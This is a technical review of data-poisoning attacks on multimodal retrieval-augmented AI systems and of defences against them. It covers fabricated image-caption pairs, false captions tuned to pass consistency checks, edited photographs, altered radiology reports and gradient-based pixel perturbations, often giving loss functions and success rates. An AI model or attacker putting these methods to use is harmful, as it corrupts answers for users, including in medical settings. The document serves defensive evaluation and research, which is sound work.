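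Replacing captions with ones generated from the images stops an attacker who can edit only the text. If a seller changes "green" to "red" under the shop's own photograph, the captioner will restore "green". But the shop loses the original caption as a second source of evidence. Its writer might have known things about the chair that the photograph doesn't show, so a conflict between the two could reveal a mistake or a fraud. A caption generated from the image will contradict it only when the captioner errs, so the image-caption check will pass almost every record, including one with a doctored photograph. Ju and colleagues designed their attack for knowledge bases that generate their own captions.

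A defender can avoid most of this loss by keeping both captions. They can use the generated caption for search and compare it with the original. The original, with its author and date, still provides facts that a picture can't show.

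## False records whose image and caption agree

An attacker can pass an image-caption check by planting a record whose image and caption support the same false claim. They can fabricate both, write a false caption that still fits a genuine photograph, or edit a photograph and let the system caption it. None of these methods needs hidden pixel changes.

### Fabricated pairs

In Ha and colleagues' black-box attack, the attacker needs only a target question and its correct answer. The attacker prompts GPT-4o for a wrong answer and a caption that would lead the system to it. The prompt also specifies that the question should retrieve the resulting picture, so for a question about a film cover, the picture should show a film cover with the right title. The attacker then uses Stable Diffusion to generate the picture from the caption. In one example, the question is what colour dress Jennie wore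 at the 2023 Met Gala. The correct answer is black, the wrong answer is white, and the caption describes a long white dress.

The table shows what happened when they planted one such record per question. The ranges cover two vision-language models, with and without reranking.

| Questions | Records given to the generator | Poisoned record retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | 1 | 36.0–68.8% | 22.4–46.4% |
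| WebQA | 2 | 58.1–69.0% | 15.3–20.2% |

Ha and colleagues attribute the lower success on WebQA to the second record, which is often genuine and may let the generator answer correctly. Some of the attacker's answers on MMQA would have appeared without the attack. When the false captions came with blank images and the system retrieved none of them, LLaVA still gave the attacker's answer to between 4.8% and 8.8% of questions. The test also used only questions that both models got wrong without retrieval, which probably made the models easier to mislead.

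The attack depends on the quality of the caption. Its success rate with LLaVA was 11.2% to 21.6% when the small open model Mistral-7B wrote the captions, compared with 22.4% to 40.0% when GPT-4o wrote them.

A wholly fabricated scene may not match genuine images of the same subject. Another of the questions asks how many characters appear in the painting *Twelfth Night*. The right answer is three, and the attacker's picture is a new painting with five. It agrees with its caption, but it would look nothing like a genuine reproduction elsewhere in the knowledge base. An attacker who keeps the genuine image avoids this mismatch.

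### False captions on genuine photographs

MM-MEPA, the attack of Edemacu and Shokri, changes only the caption. Let q, i and c be the embeddings of the question, image and caption. The attacker looks for a false caption that solves

maximise cos(q, c), subject to cos(i, c) ≥ τ

where τ is a floor on image-caption similarity, set high enough to pass the defender's check. A caption has to be readable text, so the attacker can't calculate the best embedding and convert it into words. Instead, a language model writes several candidates that fit the image and state the wrong answer exactly once. The attacker discards those below the floor and plants the remaining one that is closest to the question.

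Suppose an attacker adds a second listing for the Alder desk chair, reusing the shop's photograph of a green one. The question is "What colour is the Alder desk chair?" The ranking weights image and caption equally. The floor is 0.20, the photograph's similarity to the question is 0.30, and the genuine record scores 0.50.

| Candidate caption | Similarity to question | Similarity to photo | Record's score | Outcome |
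|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The colour of the Alder desk chair is red" | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.59 | Below the floor |
| "Alder desk chair in red, with armrests and five wheels" | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Planted |
| "Red office chair with wheels on a white background" | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.46 | Passes, but is further from the question |

The threshold lowers the planted record's ranking score by 0.07, but the record still outranks the genuine one. If the defender raised the threshold to 0.27, only the third candidate would pass, and it would rank too low to matter. But that threshold would also flag about 42% of the honest records in the invented catalogue, and the attacker could generate more candidates in response.

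In Edemacu and Shokri's experiments, clean and poisoned captions had nearly the same image-caption similarities on both WebQA and MMQA. The paper shows this with smoothed curves but doesn't give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. That rate matters because curves that overlap heavily can still differ at the low end. If poisoned captions in the invented catalogue scored 0.02 lower than honest ones on average, with the same spread, the curves would overlap by about 84%. A threshold that flagged 5% of honest records would then flag about 11% of poisoned ones, which is better than chance but still a poor defence.

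The highest success rate in the paper, 91.6%, comes from SigLIP, which found the right record for only 15.2% of MMQA questions even before the attack.

| Retriever (MMQA) | Right record found before attack | Poisoned record retrieved | Attack success, BLIP-2 | Attack success, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
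| SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |

Few people would deploy a system that rarely finds the right record. With the other retrievers, attack success ranged from 37% to 53%.

The attack success rates for BLIP-2 are probably somewhat too high as well. The percentages imply that retrieval was measured on 230 questions and attack success on 202. If so, CLIP retrieved the poisoned record for 93 questions, but BLIP-2's answers counted as successes for 101, so at least eight successes can't have come from the poisoned record. An answer counts as a success if it appears in the poisoned caption, and a short answer can appear there by chance. The attack still lowered accuracy with CLIP and LLaVA from 59.6% to 41.3%, and rewording the questions barely helped.

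These results seem to conflict with a test in which Ha and colleagues put false captions on the original images. LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to only 4.8% to 7.2% of questions, no more than when the captions came with blank images. Their system retrieved between 28.0% and 43.2% of these records, so retrieval doesn't explain the difference. The captions may, because Ha and colleagues had written theirs for fabricated pictures, and a caption about a white dress could end up beside a photograph of a black one. Edemacu and Shokri gave their language model a description of the genuine image and asked for captions that fit it. If so, a false caption that matches its image is more likely both to pass the check and to make the generator give the attacker's answer. The two tests also used different questions and scoring, which may explain some of the gap.

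A content check might catch some of these captions. For example, one falsely states that P. Susheela is wearing stud earrings, and a vision-language model asked about the earrings could detect the error from the photograph. To defeat that check too, the attacker has to change what the photograph shows.

### Edited photographs

*Vis-Poison* describes an attack that does this without supplying any text. The attacker starts with a genuine picture that answers the question. A vision-language model writes instructions for the smallest edit that would make a chosen wrong answer correct, and an image-editing model carries them out. A verifier model then checks that the new picture supports the wrong answer. One edit turned the red downspouts on an English pub black, and another replaced the book in Rembrandt's hand in a self-portrait with a sword. The procedure ran on one graphics card, and 73%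 of first attempts passed the verifier.

The experiments covered two retrieval pipelines. In one, a captioner describes every image in the knowledge base and the system searches the captions. In the other, the system compares the question directly with the images. Both pass only the top-ranked image to the generator.

An image-caption check is of little use in the first pipeline, because the caption matches the picture whether it falsely mentions the black downspouts or truthfully mentions only a pub on a street. Captioners often leave out small details, but the customer's question makes the generator focus on them.

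The table gives the results for knowledge bases of 30,000 photographs, across six generators.

| Pipeline | Edited image ranked first | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Search the generated captions | 57.2–88.0% | 40.16–65.40% |
| Compare the question with the images | 66.75–87.70% | 45.63–63.89% |

These rates include only edits that passed the verifier. The knowledge bases consisted of COCO or Flickr30k photographs, which mostly show everyday scenes, and probably contained few other pictures of the pub. The edited image might be retrieved less often from an archive with several genuine photographs of the same building.

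Even when a generator could answer correctly without retrieval, the edited image made it give the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average. Colour changes worked best, with an average success rate of 86.9% once the generator had the image. Layout changes worked 53.9% of the time.

In 180 cases where the edited image ranked first, giving the generators three images instead of one slightly lowered the attack's average success rate, from 70.6% to 63.1%. The two extra images were probably irrelevant in most cases, so this test doesn't show what would happen if one of them contradicted the edited image.

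*Vis-Poison* also tests two filters. TruFor, an image forgery detector, blocked 3.89% of the edited images. A jailbreak detector and a web-based fact-checker, applied together to the generated captions, blocked 22.78%. The fact-checker often has no false statement to look up, because a caption may not mention the edited detail. *Vis-Poison* reports no false positive rate for either filter, so it is unclear how much of the 22.78% is real detection.

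### Medical reports that are plausible but wrong

Doctors could reasonably differ on many of the judgements in a radiology report, and an attacker can exploit this. In M3Att, Yang and colleagues' attack on medical systems, GPT-5 makes small changes to genuine reports. It can change "acute" to "chronic", replace viral pneumonia with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), or turn a recommendation for an immediate CT scan into one for a follow-up in six months. In one example, it changed "Normal heart size" to "Mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart).

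Two PhD candidates in medicine struggled to pick out the rewritten reports. Their average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 of 200 texts were false and 0.09 when two were. However, they judged the texts without the X-rays and might have done better with them.

M3Att combines consistent content with small pixel changes to the X-rays, which the attacker makes so that the system retrieves them. Yang and colleagues tested seven defences against it on the IU-Xray collection with a CLIP retriever, including a check of the cosine similarity between each image and its report. Without a defence, at least one poisoned record reached the top five for 75.87% of queries. The similarity check reduced this to 57.89%, while none of the other six defences got it below 70.44%.

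The check had much less effect on the top-ranked record, where the rate fell only from 32.56% to 29.87%. Discarding records with unusually high similarity to the query instead reduced it to 25.17%.

Yang and colleagues say the check left the attack's retrieval success largely unchanged. That seems too pessimistic, since success in the top five fell by 18 percentage points. But they don't say how many genuine reports the check removed, and a strict enough filter could produce the same fall by discarding much of the archive.

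The check may also have detected the altered X-rays rather than the false reports. Replacing "normal heart size" with "mild cardiomegaly" probably moves a report's embedding very little, while the attacker chooses the pixel changes to move the image's embedding. If so, the check would catch fewer false reports attached to unaltered X-rays, although the system would retrieve those reports less often.

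### Why agreement doesn't show truth

If the invented shop really sold red Alder chairs, an honest record could have the same photograph and caption as the fraudulent one with the recoloured chair. A check that uses only the photograph, the caption and the customer's question would give both records the same result, so it couldn't flag the fraudulent record without also flagging the honest one.

A better encoder or captioner can't help a consistency check catch a false record whose image and caption agree, because there is no contradiction to find. This limit affects much of the current defence work. Liu and colleagues note in *DSPrompt* that few retrieval-side defences exist for multimodal RAG and that most rely on image-text consistency.

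A checker may need outside knowledge to recognise even a visible conflict between an image and its caption. *MIC* (2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs each news caption with both its genuine photograph and an edited version. Each edit changes something visible in the picture, but to judge whether the change conflicts with the caption, a checker has to know about the event and its geographic, cultural or temporal context.

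A vision-language model can supply some of this knowledge from memory. On average, the six generators in *Vis-Poison* answered 49.3% of the questions correctly without retrieval. For those questions, a system could compare the model's answer from memory with its answer after seeing the image. But this can't help with questions the model can't answer from memory, such as the colour of the Alder chair.

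Eletter and colleagues tested routers that make such comparisons. Their best one, Field-Selector, averaged 0.816 across clean and false text passages, compared with 0.699 for always using all the evidence. A much simpler gate that used only the text passages, without the images or candidate answers, scored 0.800. The difference between Field-Selector and the gate was not statistically clear, so comparing the answers may have added little to assessing the text alone.

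### Checking regions of the image

Edemacu and Shokri suggest checks that match parts of a caption to regions of the image. For the caption "Alder desk chair in red", such a check would find the chair and compare its colour with the word "red". This should work better than comparing embeddings of the whole image and the whole caption, where one wrong word has little effect if the rest are right.

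Current models are fairly poor at finding the region, though. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) asked models to explain what was wrong with a caption and draw a box around the evidence. They scored each box by its overlap with a human annotator's box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When the required overlap was only 0.3, the best model, GPT-5, succeeded 34.1% of the time. At 0.5, the best model was Qwen3-VL-30B, with 22.8%. Training a smaller model on annotated examples raised its success rate at 0.3 from 15.1% to 42.6%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

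The written explanations were more useful. GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 on average, although it also did the scoring and may have favoured its own answers. A moderator who reads that the chair is green doesn't need an exact box to find the error. False alarms may be a problem. On captions with no error, GPT-5 scored only 58, while InternVL-3.5-8B, the weakest model at explaining errors overall, scored 82. This suggests that models better at explaining errors may also report more errors that don't exist. The errors in this benchmark are AI models' mistakes rather than an attacker's lies, so the results are only a rough guide to poisoning.

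Region-level checks would be most useful against MM-MEPA when the false detail is visible. They can't check a false date or price that has no corresponding region in the image. They would also pass a record whose image was fabricated or edited to match a caption describing a red chair, since the region containing the chair really is red.

Checking the part of the image relevant to the question has the same weakness. Ju and colleagues call for verification that takes the query into account, which makes sense for their attack, where the image is irrelevant. But in the pub example, the question would lead the checker to the downspouts, and the checker would confirm that they are black.

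### Comparing several retrievers

Edemacu and Shokri also propose searching with several retrievers and filtering out records on which the retrievers disagree. This could expose a record that an attacker has tuned to one encoder. It is less promising for a record that is clearly about the question's subject, since any good retriever should find it.

In their own WebQA results, CLIP and FLAVA each retrieved the poisoned record for 89.1% of questions, and OpenCLIP did so for 94.1%. The three miss rates add up to 27.7%, so all three models retrieved the record for at least 72.3% of questions, assuming that each faced the same poisoned records. A filter based on disagreement among the models would have found none in those cases.

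SigLIP's results did differ from the other models', as it retrieved the poisoned record for only 11.4% of WebQA questions. But before the attack it retrieved a correct record for only 15.7% of them, so its results would differ from the others' on unpoisoned records too.

The proposal looks better on MMQA, where CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP each retrieved the poisoned record for about 40% of questions. If they often failed on different questions, disagreement between them would be a useful warning. Edemacu and Shokri don't report how often the three models failed on the same questions, which a defender would need to know.

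The number of false alarms also depends on which retrievers the defender uses. Before the attack, CLIP found the right MMQA record for 96.5% of questions and OpenCLIP for 97.8%, so their top results differed on at most 5.7% of questions. FLAVA found it for only 69.1%, so its top result differed from CLIP's on at least 27.4%. The defender therefore needs accurate retrievers that make different mistakes, and CLIP and OpenCLIP may be too similar for that.

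## Pixel changes that steer retrieval and leave the caption intact

An attacker can tune an image to one retriever by making many tiny pixel changes that together move its embedding next to a question's. People and captioners may still describe the image as they did before, so its caption stays accurate. Comparing several retrievers is most promising against images tuned to one of them.

### How tiny changes add up

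A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, consists of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can calculate the gradient of the image's similarity to a question, which shows whether raising or lowering each number would increase the similarity. The attacker shifts every number slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. After each step, they trim any change that exceeds a limit, ε, so that the picture still looks the same. With a limit of 8/255, no value can change by more than 8 of the 255 steps in its range.

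Suppose raising one value from its minimum to its maximum changes the similarity by 0.0001. If the attacker moves all 150,528 values by 8/255, each in the helpful direction, and the effects add up, the similarity rises by about 0.47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.001. This fits a test in which Ju and colleagues added weak and strong random noise to pictures unrelated to 1,000 questions. None of the pictures reached the top three for any question.

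A captioner processes the same pixels as the retrieval model but computes something different, so pixel changes chosen for their effect on the retrieval model's embedding can have little effect on the caption.

An attacker can move an image's embedding almost anywhere. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes images aligned with unrelated text. These images misled search, classification and text generation. The attack also worked on Amazon's Titan embeddings, whose parameters aren't public.

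### One question or every question

LPA-Rt, the white-box version of the localized attack by Ha and colleagues, starts from the black-box version's fabricated picture and runs 50 gradient steps toward the target question. On MMQA, CLIP ranked the poisoned record first for 88.8% of questions, up from 36.0% with the black-box version, and LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to 56.8%, up from 22.4%. On WebQA, retrieval rose from 58.1% to 99.8%, but the share of questions that got the attacker's answer rose only from 19.4% to 23.0%, probably again because the generator receives a second record there.

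The globalized attack optimises one image to maximise the sum of its similarities to all the questions. If all the embeddings have length one, that sum equals the dot product of the image embedding with the sum of the question embeddings, so the attack moves the image embedding toward the average question embedding. With five such records in the knowledge base, the correct record reached the generator for 1.6% of MMQA questions and no WebQA questions. LLaVA's accuracy on MMQA fell from 59.2% to 8.8%.

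A stronger version of the attack plants a single image, which the attacker also adjusts to make the reranker output "Yes" and the generator output "sorry". With Qwen-VL-Chat generating the answers and no reranking, accuracy on MMQA fell from 56.0% to 1.6%. The attack was much weaker when the reranker and generator were different models. With LLaVA reranking and Qwen-VL-Chat generating, accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%.

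These global images start as random noise and show nothing recognisable, so a moderator or a captioner could easily catch them. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, got a similar effect from ordinary pictures. They moved a picture's embedding toward the average embedding of 100 captions while limiting each pixel change to 16/255, so that an advertisement, for example, would still look like one. One altered picture ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, whereas no unaltered picture ranked first for more than 102.

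A defender could find a record like that by counting how often the system retrieves it. But an attacker can also target a single topic, such as cars, so that the record appears only where it might belong. Zhang and colleagues found that known remedies for over-retrieved items didn't work against these narrower attacks.

### Clean-label and dirty-label records

In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu and colleagues attack systems that take a photo and a question together. For the question about the White House photo, the attacker might want the answer "Buckingham Palace". The attacker has a language model write a description that leads to this answer, then puts the user's question in front of the description to form the caption.

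For a dirty-label record, the attacker attaches this caption to a copy of the user's photo. This requires no access to any model, but the image and caption visibly disagree. For a clean-label record, the attacker has DALL·E 3 draw a picture from the description, which would show Buckingham Palace, then changes its pixels by up to 32/255 until the retriever places the whole record close to the user's photo and question. The description may be true of the generated picture and is false only when used as evidence about the White House.

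Liu and colleagues chose 50 questions from each dataset and planted five records for each question. The system retrieved three records per question. OVEN is a set of questions about identifying things in photographs. The table gives averages over eight generators.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned share of retrieved records | Attacker's answer given | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, no attack | – | – | 94% |
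| InfoSeek, clean-label | 97% | 90% | 6% |
| InfoSeek, dirty-label | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| OVEN, no attack | – | – | 81% |
| OVEN, clean-label | 95% | 86% | 11% |
| OVEN, dirty-label | 100% | 94% | 4% |

The dirty-label attack does slightly better than the clean-label attack, but an image-caption check has a real chance of detecting it. Removing exact duplicate images also cut its success on InfoSeek from 98% to 54%, but had no effect on clean-label records. An image-caption check would find little wrong with clean-label records, and RoCLIP barely affected them either.

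Clean-label records depend on both the pixel changes and the question at the start of the caption. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator on InfoSeek, the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 28% without the pixel changes and to 32% without the question. Few legitimate captions begin with a customer's exact question, so a simple text filter might catch many of these records. Attackers could get around it by rewording the question as a statement.

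Liu and colleagues also changed how the system searches. They tested these changes on 20 InfoSeek questions, so each question counts for five percentage points.

| How the system searches | Right answers, no attack | Clean-label success | Dirty-label success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text together | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Image only | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Text only | 15% | 75% | 40% |
| Separate searches, results merged | 60% | 65% | 85% |

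All three alternatives reduced attack success, but none is attractive. The mildest, which merged two separate searches, lowered ordinary accuracy by 35 points, and most attacks still succeeded.

Purification did better against clean-label records. It alters each image to disrupt hidden changes, then restores the content with a diffusion model. On OVEN, it lowered the success rate of clean-label records by 66 points. If the starting rate was 88%, as in the other tests, that left about 22%. Clean-label records without pixel changes also succeeded 22% of the time on OVEN, so purification seems to have removed nearly all the benefit of the changes. It had little effect on dirty-label records, whose images need no hidden changes.

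However, purification lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack. Processing OVEN's 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four A100 graphics cards, or roughly one second of graphics-card time per image, which is much less than MirrorCheck needs.

### Unrelated images with accurate captions

FAIRP, which Ju and colleagues published in November 2026, targets knowledge bases that caption uploaded images automatically. The attacker uploads altered pictures unrelated to the question. Their captions are accurate, but these records push the record containing the answer out of the results.

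The attacker needs to know the question and the parameters of the retriever's image encoder and the captioner, but doesn't need access to the generator. They adjust the pixels to minimise

retrieval loss + 0.1 × caption loss + 0.1 × appearance loss

The retrieval loss is max(0, b + κ − s), where s is the similarity between the altered image and the query, b is the highest score of any genuine record, and κ is a margin set to 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the image outscores the best genuine record by 0.3.

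The image needs the margin because fused scoring combines it with a caption about something else, which lowers the record's similarity to the query. Suppose the best genuine record scores 0.50, and the new caption has a similarity of 0.10 to the query and 0.20 to the image. If the image scores 0.51, just above the genuine record, the combined record scores (0.51 + 0.10) / √2.4, or about 0.39, and ranks below the genuine one. With the margin, the image scores 0.80 and the combined record scores about 0.58, enough to rank first.

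The caption loss keeps the description accurate. The attacker first runs the captioner on the original picture and saves the result. During optimisation, the loss rises whenever the altered picture makes that caption less probable, word by word. The appearance loss penalises changes that would be visible according to a model of human vision, and abrupt variation between neighbouring pixels. Ju and colleagues set no fixed ε, but by one standard measure the average change was equivalent to about 7 steps out of 255.

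The attack was tested on InfoSeek's 481,782 records, with three poisoned images and three retrieved records per question, across three retrievers and four generators. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the captions. An attack counted as successful if it turned an answer that retrieval had made correct into a wrong one.

With image and caption weighted equally, the average success rate was 77.6% when the attacker optimised the images for each question, and 51.6% when 75 images had to cover 740 questions in 25 categories.

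These percentages cover only the questions that retrieval had helped with, and in some cases there were few. For CLIP with Qwen2.5-VL, there were 35 such questions among 1,000 under one scoring method, and the attack succeeded on 24 of them. Across all 1,000 questions, average accuracy fell from 30.4% to about 17%, almost exactly the generators' accuracy without retrieval. The attack therefore cancels the benefit of retrieval but does little further harm to accuracy.

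The wrong answers may also do less harm than those in the targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong answer. In one example, the system stopped identifying a grape species correctly and answered "Unknown", which counts as a success for the attacker.

On the other hand, this attack works on questions that are hard to target with edited images. *Vis-Poison* relies on a visible detail that answers the question, such as the colour of a downspout. Ju and colleagues classify 801 of their 1,000 questions as being about facts that a picture doesn't show, such as the year a castle was built.

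The attack works much better when poisoned images fill all the retrieved places. With SigLIP and image-only ranking, a single poisoned image reached the top three for every question, but the attack succeeded on only 22.8% of them. With three poisoned images, it succeeded on 95.2%. Retrieving more records, or limiting how many can come from one contributor, would make the attack harder.

### What the caption loss changes for defenders

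The most important result for consistency checks comes from a version that used one model as both retriever and captioner. This should be the hardest case for the attacker, because changes that mislead the search are likely to mislead the captioner too. Ju and colleagues counted a caption as preserved only if the captions of the original and altered pictures matched character for character. They scored the answers with rules and with a language model.

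| Model | Caption loss | Captions preserved | Attack success (rules) | Attack success (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 1.8% | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| BLIP | Yes | 73.2% | 43.2% | 52.6% |
| CoCa | No | 0.4% | 49.3% | 56.3% |
| CoCa | Yes | 79.4% | 52.0% | 58.1% |

Without the caption loss, almost every caption changed, often absurdly. In one case, a picture of someone doing a trick on a bike was captioned as animals on a race track. A moderator or an automatic check using another captioner would catch that. With the loss, most captions stayed identical and the attack worked about as well. Some of the changed captions were still accurate. For example, one changed from describing a family of musicians playing instruments in a living room to describing a family playing music together there.

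A separate captioner doesn't give the defender the same warning. In the main experiments, where Qwen2-VL wrote the captions, 67.5% survived without the caption loss and 89.8% survived with it. The pixel changes targeted the retriever, so a different model mostly described the pictures as if they were unaltered.

Ju and colleagues explain this partly by measuring which areas of a picture each task depends on. They blurred one small square at a time, at 169 overlapping positions, and recorded how much the retrieval score and the caption's probability changed. On average, the two tasks shared 30.9% of their 34 most sensitive positions, compared with 20.1% expected by chance.

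The two tasks share some of their most sensitive areas but differ on most of them, so an attacker could disturb one more than the other. The measurement is only indirect evidence of this, because Ju and colleagues blurred the user's pictures, while the attack alters stored ones and spreads its changes over the whole image. The count also treats neighbouring squares as entirely different, although they overlap by half. The preserved captions are better evidence that the attacker can affect the two tasks separately.

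Ju and colleagues' results clearly support their conclusion that a record can have a matching image and caption without being relevant. But they didn't run a consistency filter on the poisoned records in either the main paper or the supplement. In the supplement, they tested ordinary image processing on 100 attacks that had succeeded. After JPEG compression, slight blurring or light cropping, 93 to 96 still worked. After the images were shrunk by 10% and enlarged again, 74 still worked.

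A filter that compares images with their captions might catch more poisoned records than expected, depending on its encoder. With an independent encoder, a photo of a bike trick would most likely still match a caption about a bike trick, and the record would pass. But in the retriever's own encoder, the attacker has moved the image's embedding toward a question about grapes. The caption's embedding hasn't moved, so the similarity between the two has probably fallen.

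For this attack, the compromised encoder may be better for comparing the image with the caption. A large gap between the two encoders' scores for the same record would also be suspicious. This may be why a similarity check removed some of the altered X-rays in the M3Att experiments. It wouldn't help against LPA-Rt, which moves the image toward a question on the same subject as its caption.

### Whether a second model helps

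An independent encoder is more useful for comparing the image with the question. When Ju and colleagues tested images optimised for one retriever on a different one, a poisoned record reached the top three for only 3% of questions. A second retriever would therefore reject nearly all of these records, because once the hidden changes stop working, neither the picture nor its caption is relevant to the question.

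Ha and colleagues report that LPA-Rt images optimised for CLIP transfer well to OpenCLIP and SigLIP, but those images are already relevant to the question before their pixels are changed. The table separates the effect of the pixel changes from that of relevance by comparing the same kind of image on MMQA with and without changes targeting CLIP.

| Captions written by | How the system ranks images | Poisoned record retrieved, unaltered image | Poisoned record retrieved, altered image |
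|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CLIP | 36.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | CLIP, then reranking by LLaVA | 43.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | CLIP, then reranking by Qwen-VL-Chat | 49.6% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenCLIP | 44.8% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | CLIP | 25.6% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-7B | OpenCLIP | 24.8% | 69.6% |

With GPT-4o's captions, the pixel changes added 53 percentage points on CLIP but only 8 on OpenCLIP, so most of the apparent transfer came from the pictures' content. Reranking with Qwen-VL-Chat reduced the gain to about 2 points, which is encouraging because the reranker is in effect a second model judging whether the image is relevant.

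The results are less reassuring for Mistral-7B's captions, where the changes added 45 points on OpenCLIP. These images also did better on CLIP itself, so the attackers may have optimised them harder, but Ha and colleagues don't explain the difference. An encoder that resembles CLIP less than OpenCLIP does might have resisted the changes better.

*Poisoned-MRAG* also reports high success with three retrievers. The clean-label attack succeeded on 94%, 86% and 76% of questions. The dirty-label attack succeeded on 96% to 98%, which Liu and colleagues describe as strong transferability. This consistency is unsurprising, because dirty-label records copy the user's photo and aren't tuned to any retriever. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best settings for the clean-label attack may vary with the retriever, which implies that they optimised the images separately for each one. If so, the clean-label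 figures show that the attack works on several retrievers, but not that the same images work on all of them.

Unlike the attacks above, *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to fool a model the attacker can't see. It alters the X-ray that a user submits, rather than a stored record, so that the system retrieves reports of the wrong disease. The attacker optimises the changes on several substitute models at once, moving the X-ray closer to false reports and further from the correct one, with a penalty for changes that affect the substitutes differently. The attacker then refines the result on substitutes held back from the first stage, to simulate an unknown target.

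Shang and colleagues changed the pixels of 100 normal chest X-rays by up to 8/255 to try to make a system report pneumonia. With LLaVA-Med as the generator, they succeeded 98% of the time with the retriever PMC-CLIP, 66% with BiomedCLIP and 63% with MONET. Two earlier methods that also used several substitute models reached at least 93% on PMC-CLIP, but no more than 31% on BiomedCLIP and 2% on MONET. The attack still succeeded 43% to 57% of the time with LLaVA-Med after each of four ways of cleaning the input image, including purification with a diffusion model.

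These rates probably overstate the threat to a large knowledge base. The test knowledge base held 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones, so half of all records suited the attacker. Getting a particular picture into the top three results in a knowledge base the size of InfoSeek requires much more precise control of its embedding.

Still, an attacker could apply the same approach to stored images. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes optimising a single set of pixel changes over many CLIP encoders, with an objective that works for any architecture, training or embedding size. The 3% figure measures how an attack on one retriever performs on another, so it should not be treated as the detection rate against an attacker who expects two retrievers.

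### Testing a check against an attacker who knows about it

Testing a defense only against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it can be misleading. If a knowledge base uses BLIP for both search and captioning, and a second model verifies each new caption, this check might look almost perfect against the attack without the caption loss, which changed 98% of captions. When the attacker adds the loss, only 27% of captions change, and some of those remain accurate, so the same check would miss most of the poisoned images.

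Zhang and colleagues give practical reasons to assume that the attacker knows the system. Many retrievers are public models, attackers can sometimes reconstruct private ones, and breaches may expose parameters. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Secrecy can still make attacks harder, as it did for the undisclosed judge models in the tests on page images, but a defender can't know how long the secrecy will last.

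An attacker who can calculate gradients through the check can add it to their objective. In the earlier record, the image has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and the caption has a similarity of 0.10. With those values, the similarity between image and caption can geometrically be as high as 0.68. The attacker could hold it at 0.25, above the invented shop's threshold of 0.20, and the record would still outscore the genuine one, at about 0.57 to 0.50. Nobody has shown that pixel changes can reach exactly this point, but the version of PoisonedEye adapted to RoCLIP uses the same idea.

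When the attacker can't get a useful gradient from the check, they can make many candidates and test them on a private copy of the check. If each candidate has an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one does. A 90% detection rate then does little more than add to the attacker's computing time. Limiting how many images one account can upload doesn't help, because the attacker never uploads the failures.

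In a fair test, the attacker knows the check and its threshold, has a realistic amount of computing power, and can build new records. The results should include how many of those records pass, how many of the passing records still change the answer, and the false positive rate at that threshold. If a record passes but no longer ranks highly enough to be retrieved, the defense has still worked. A second encoder could protect the system this way if no image can satisfy both encoders while keeping its appearance and caption. Ju and colleagues didn't test that combination.

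The same applies to defences that clean the image. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., 2025) uses a generative model to rebuild several versions of a suspicious input and combines the results by consensus. On ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and other media, this reduced the success of illusion attacks to nearly zero and improved the alignment of unaltered inputs. That compares well with the 12-point drop in accuracy that purification caused on OVEN.

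An informed attacker would include the generative model in the optimisation and look for changes that survive when the image is rebuilt. Random sampling and MirrorCheck's random choice of encoders make this harder, because changes that survive one draw may fail in the next. Measuring how much harder requires a test attacker who optimises for the average result over many random draws, because tuning the image to a single draw will make the defence look stronger than it is.
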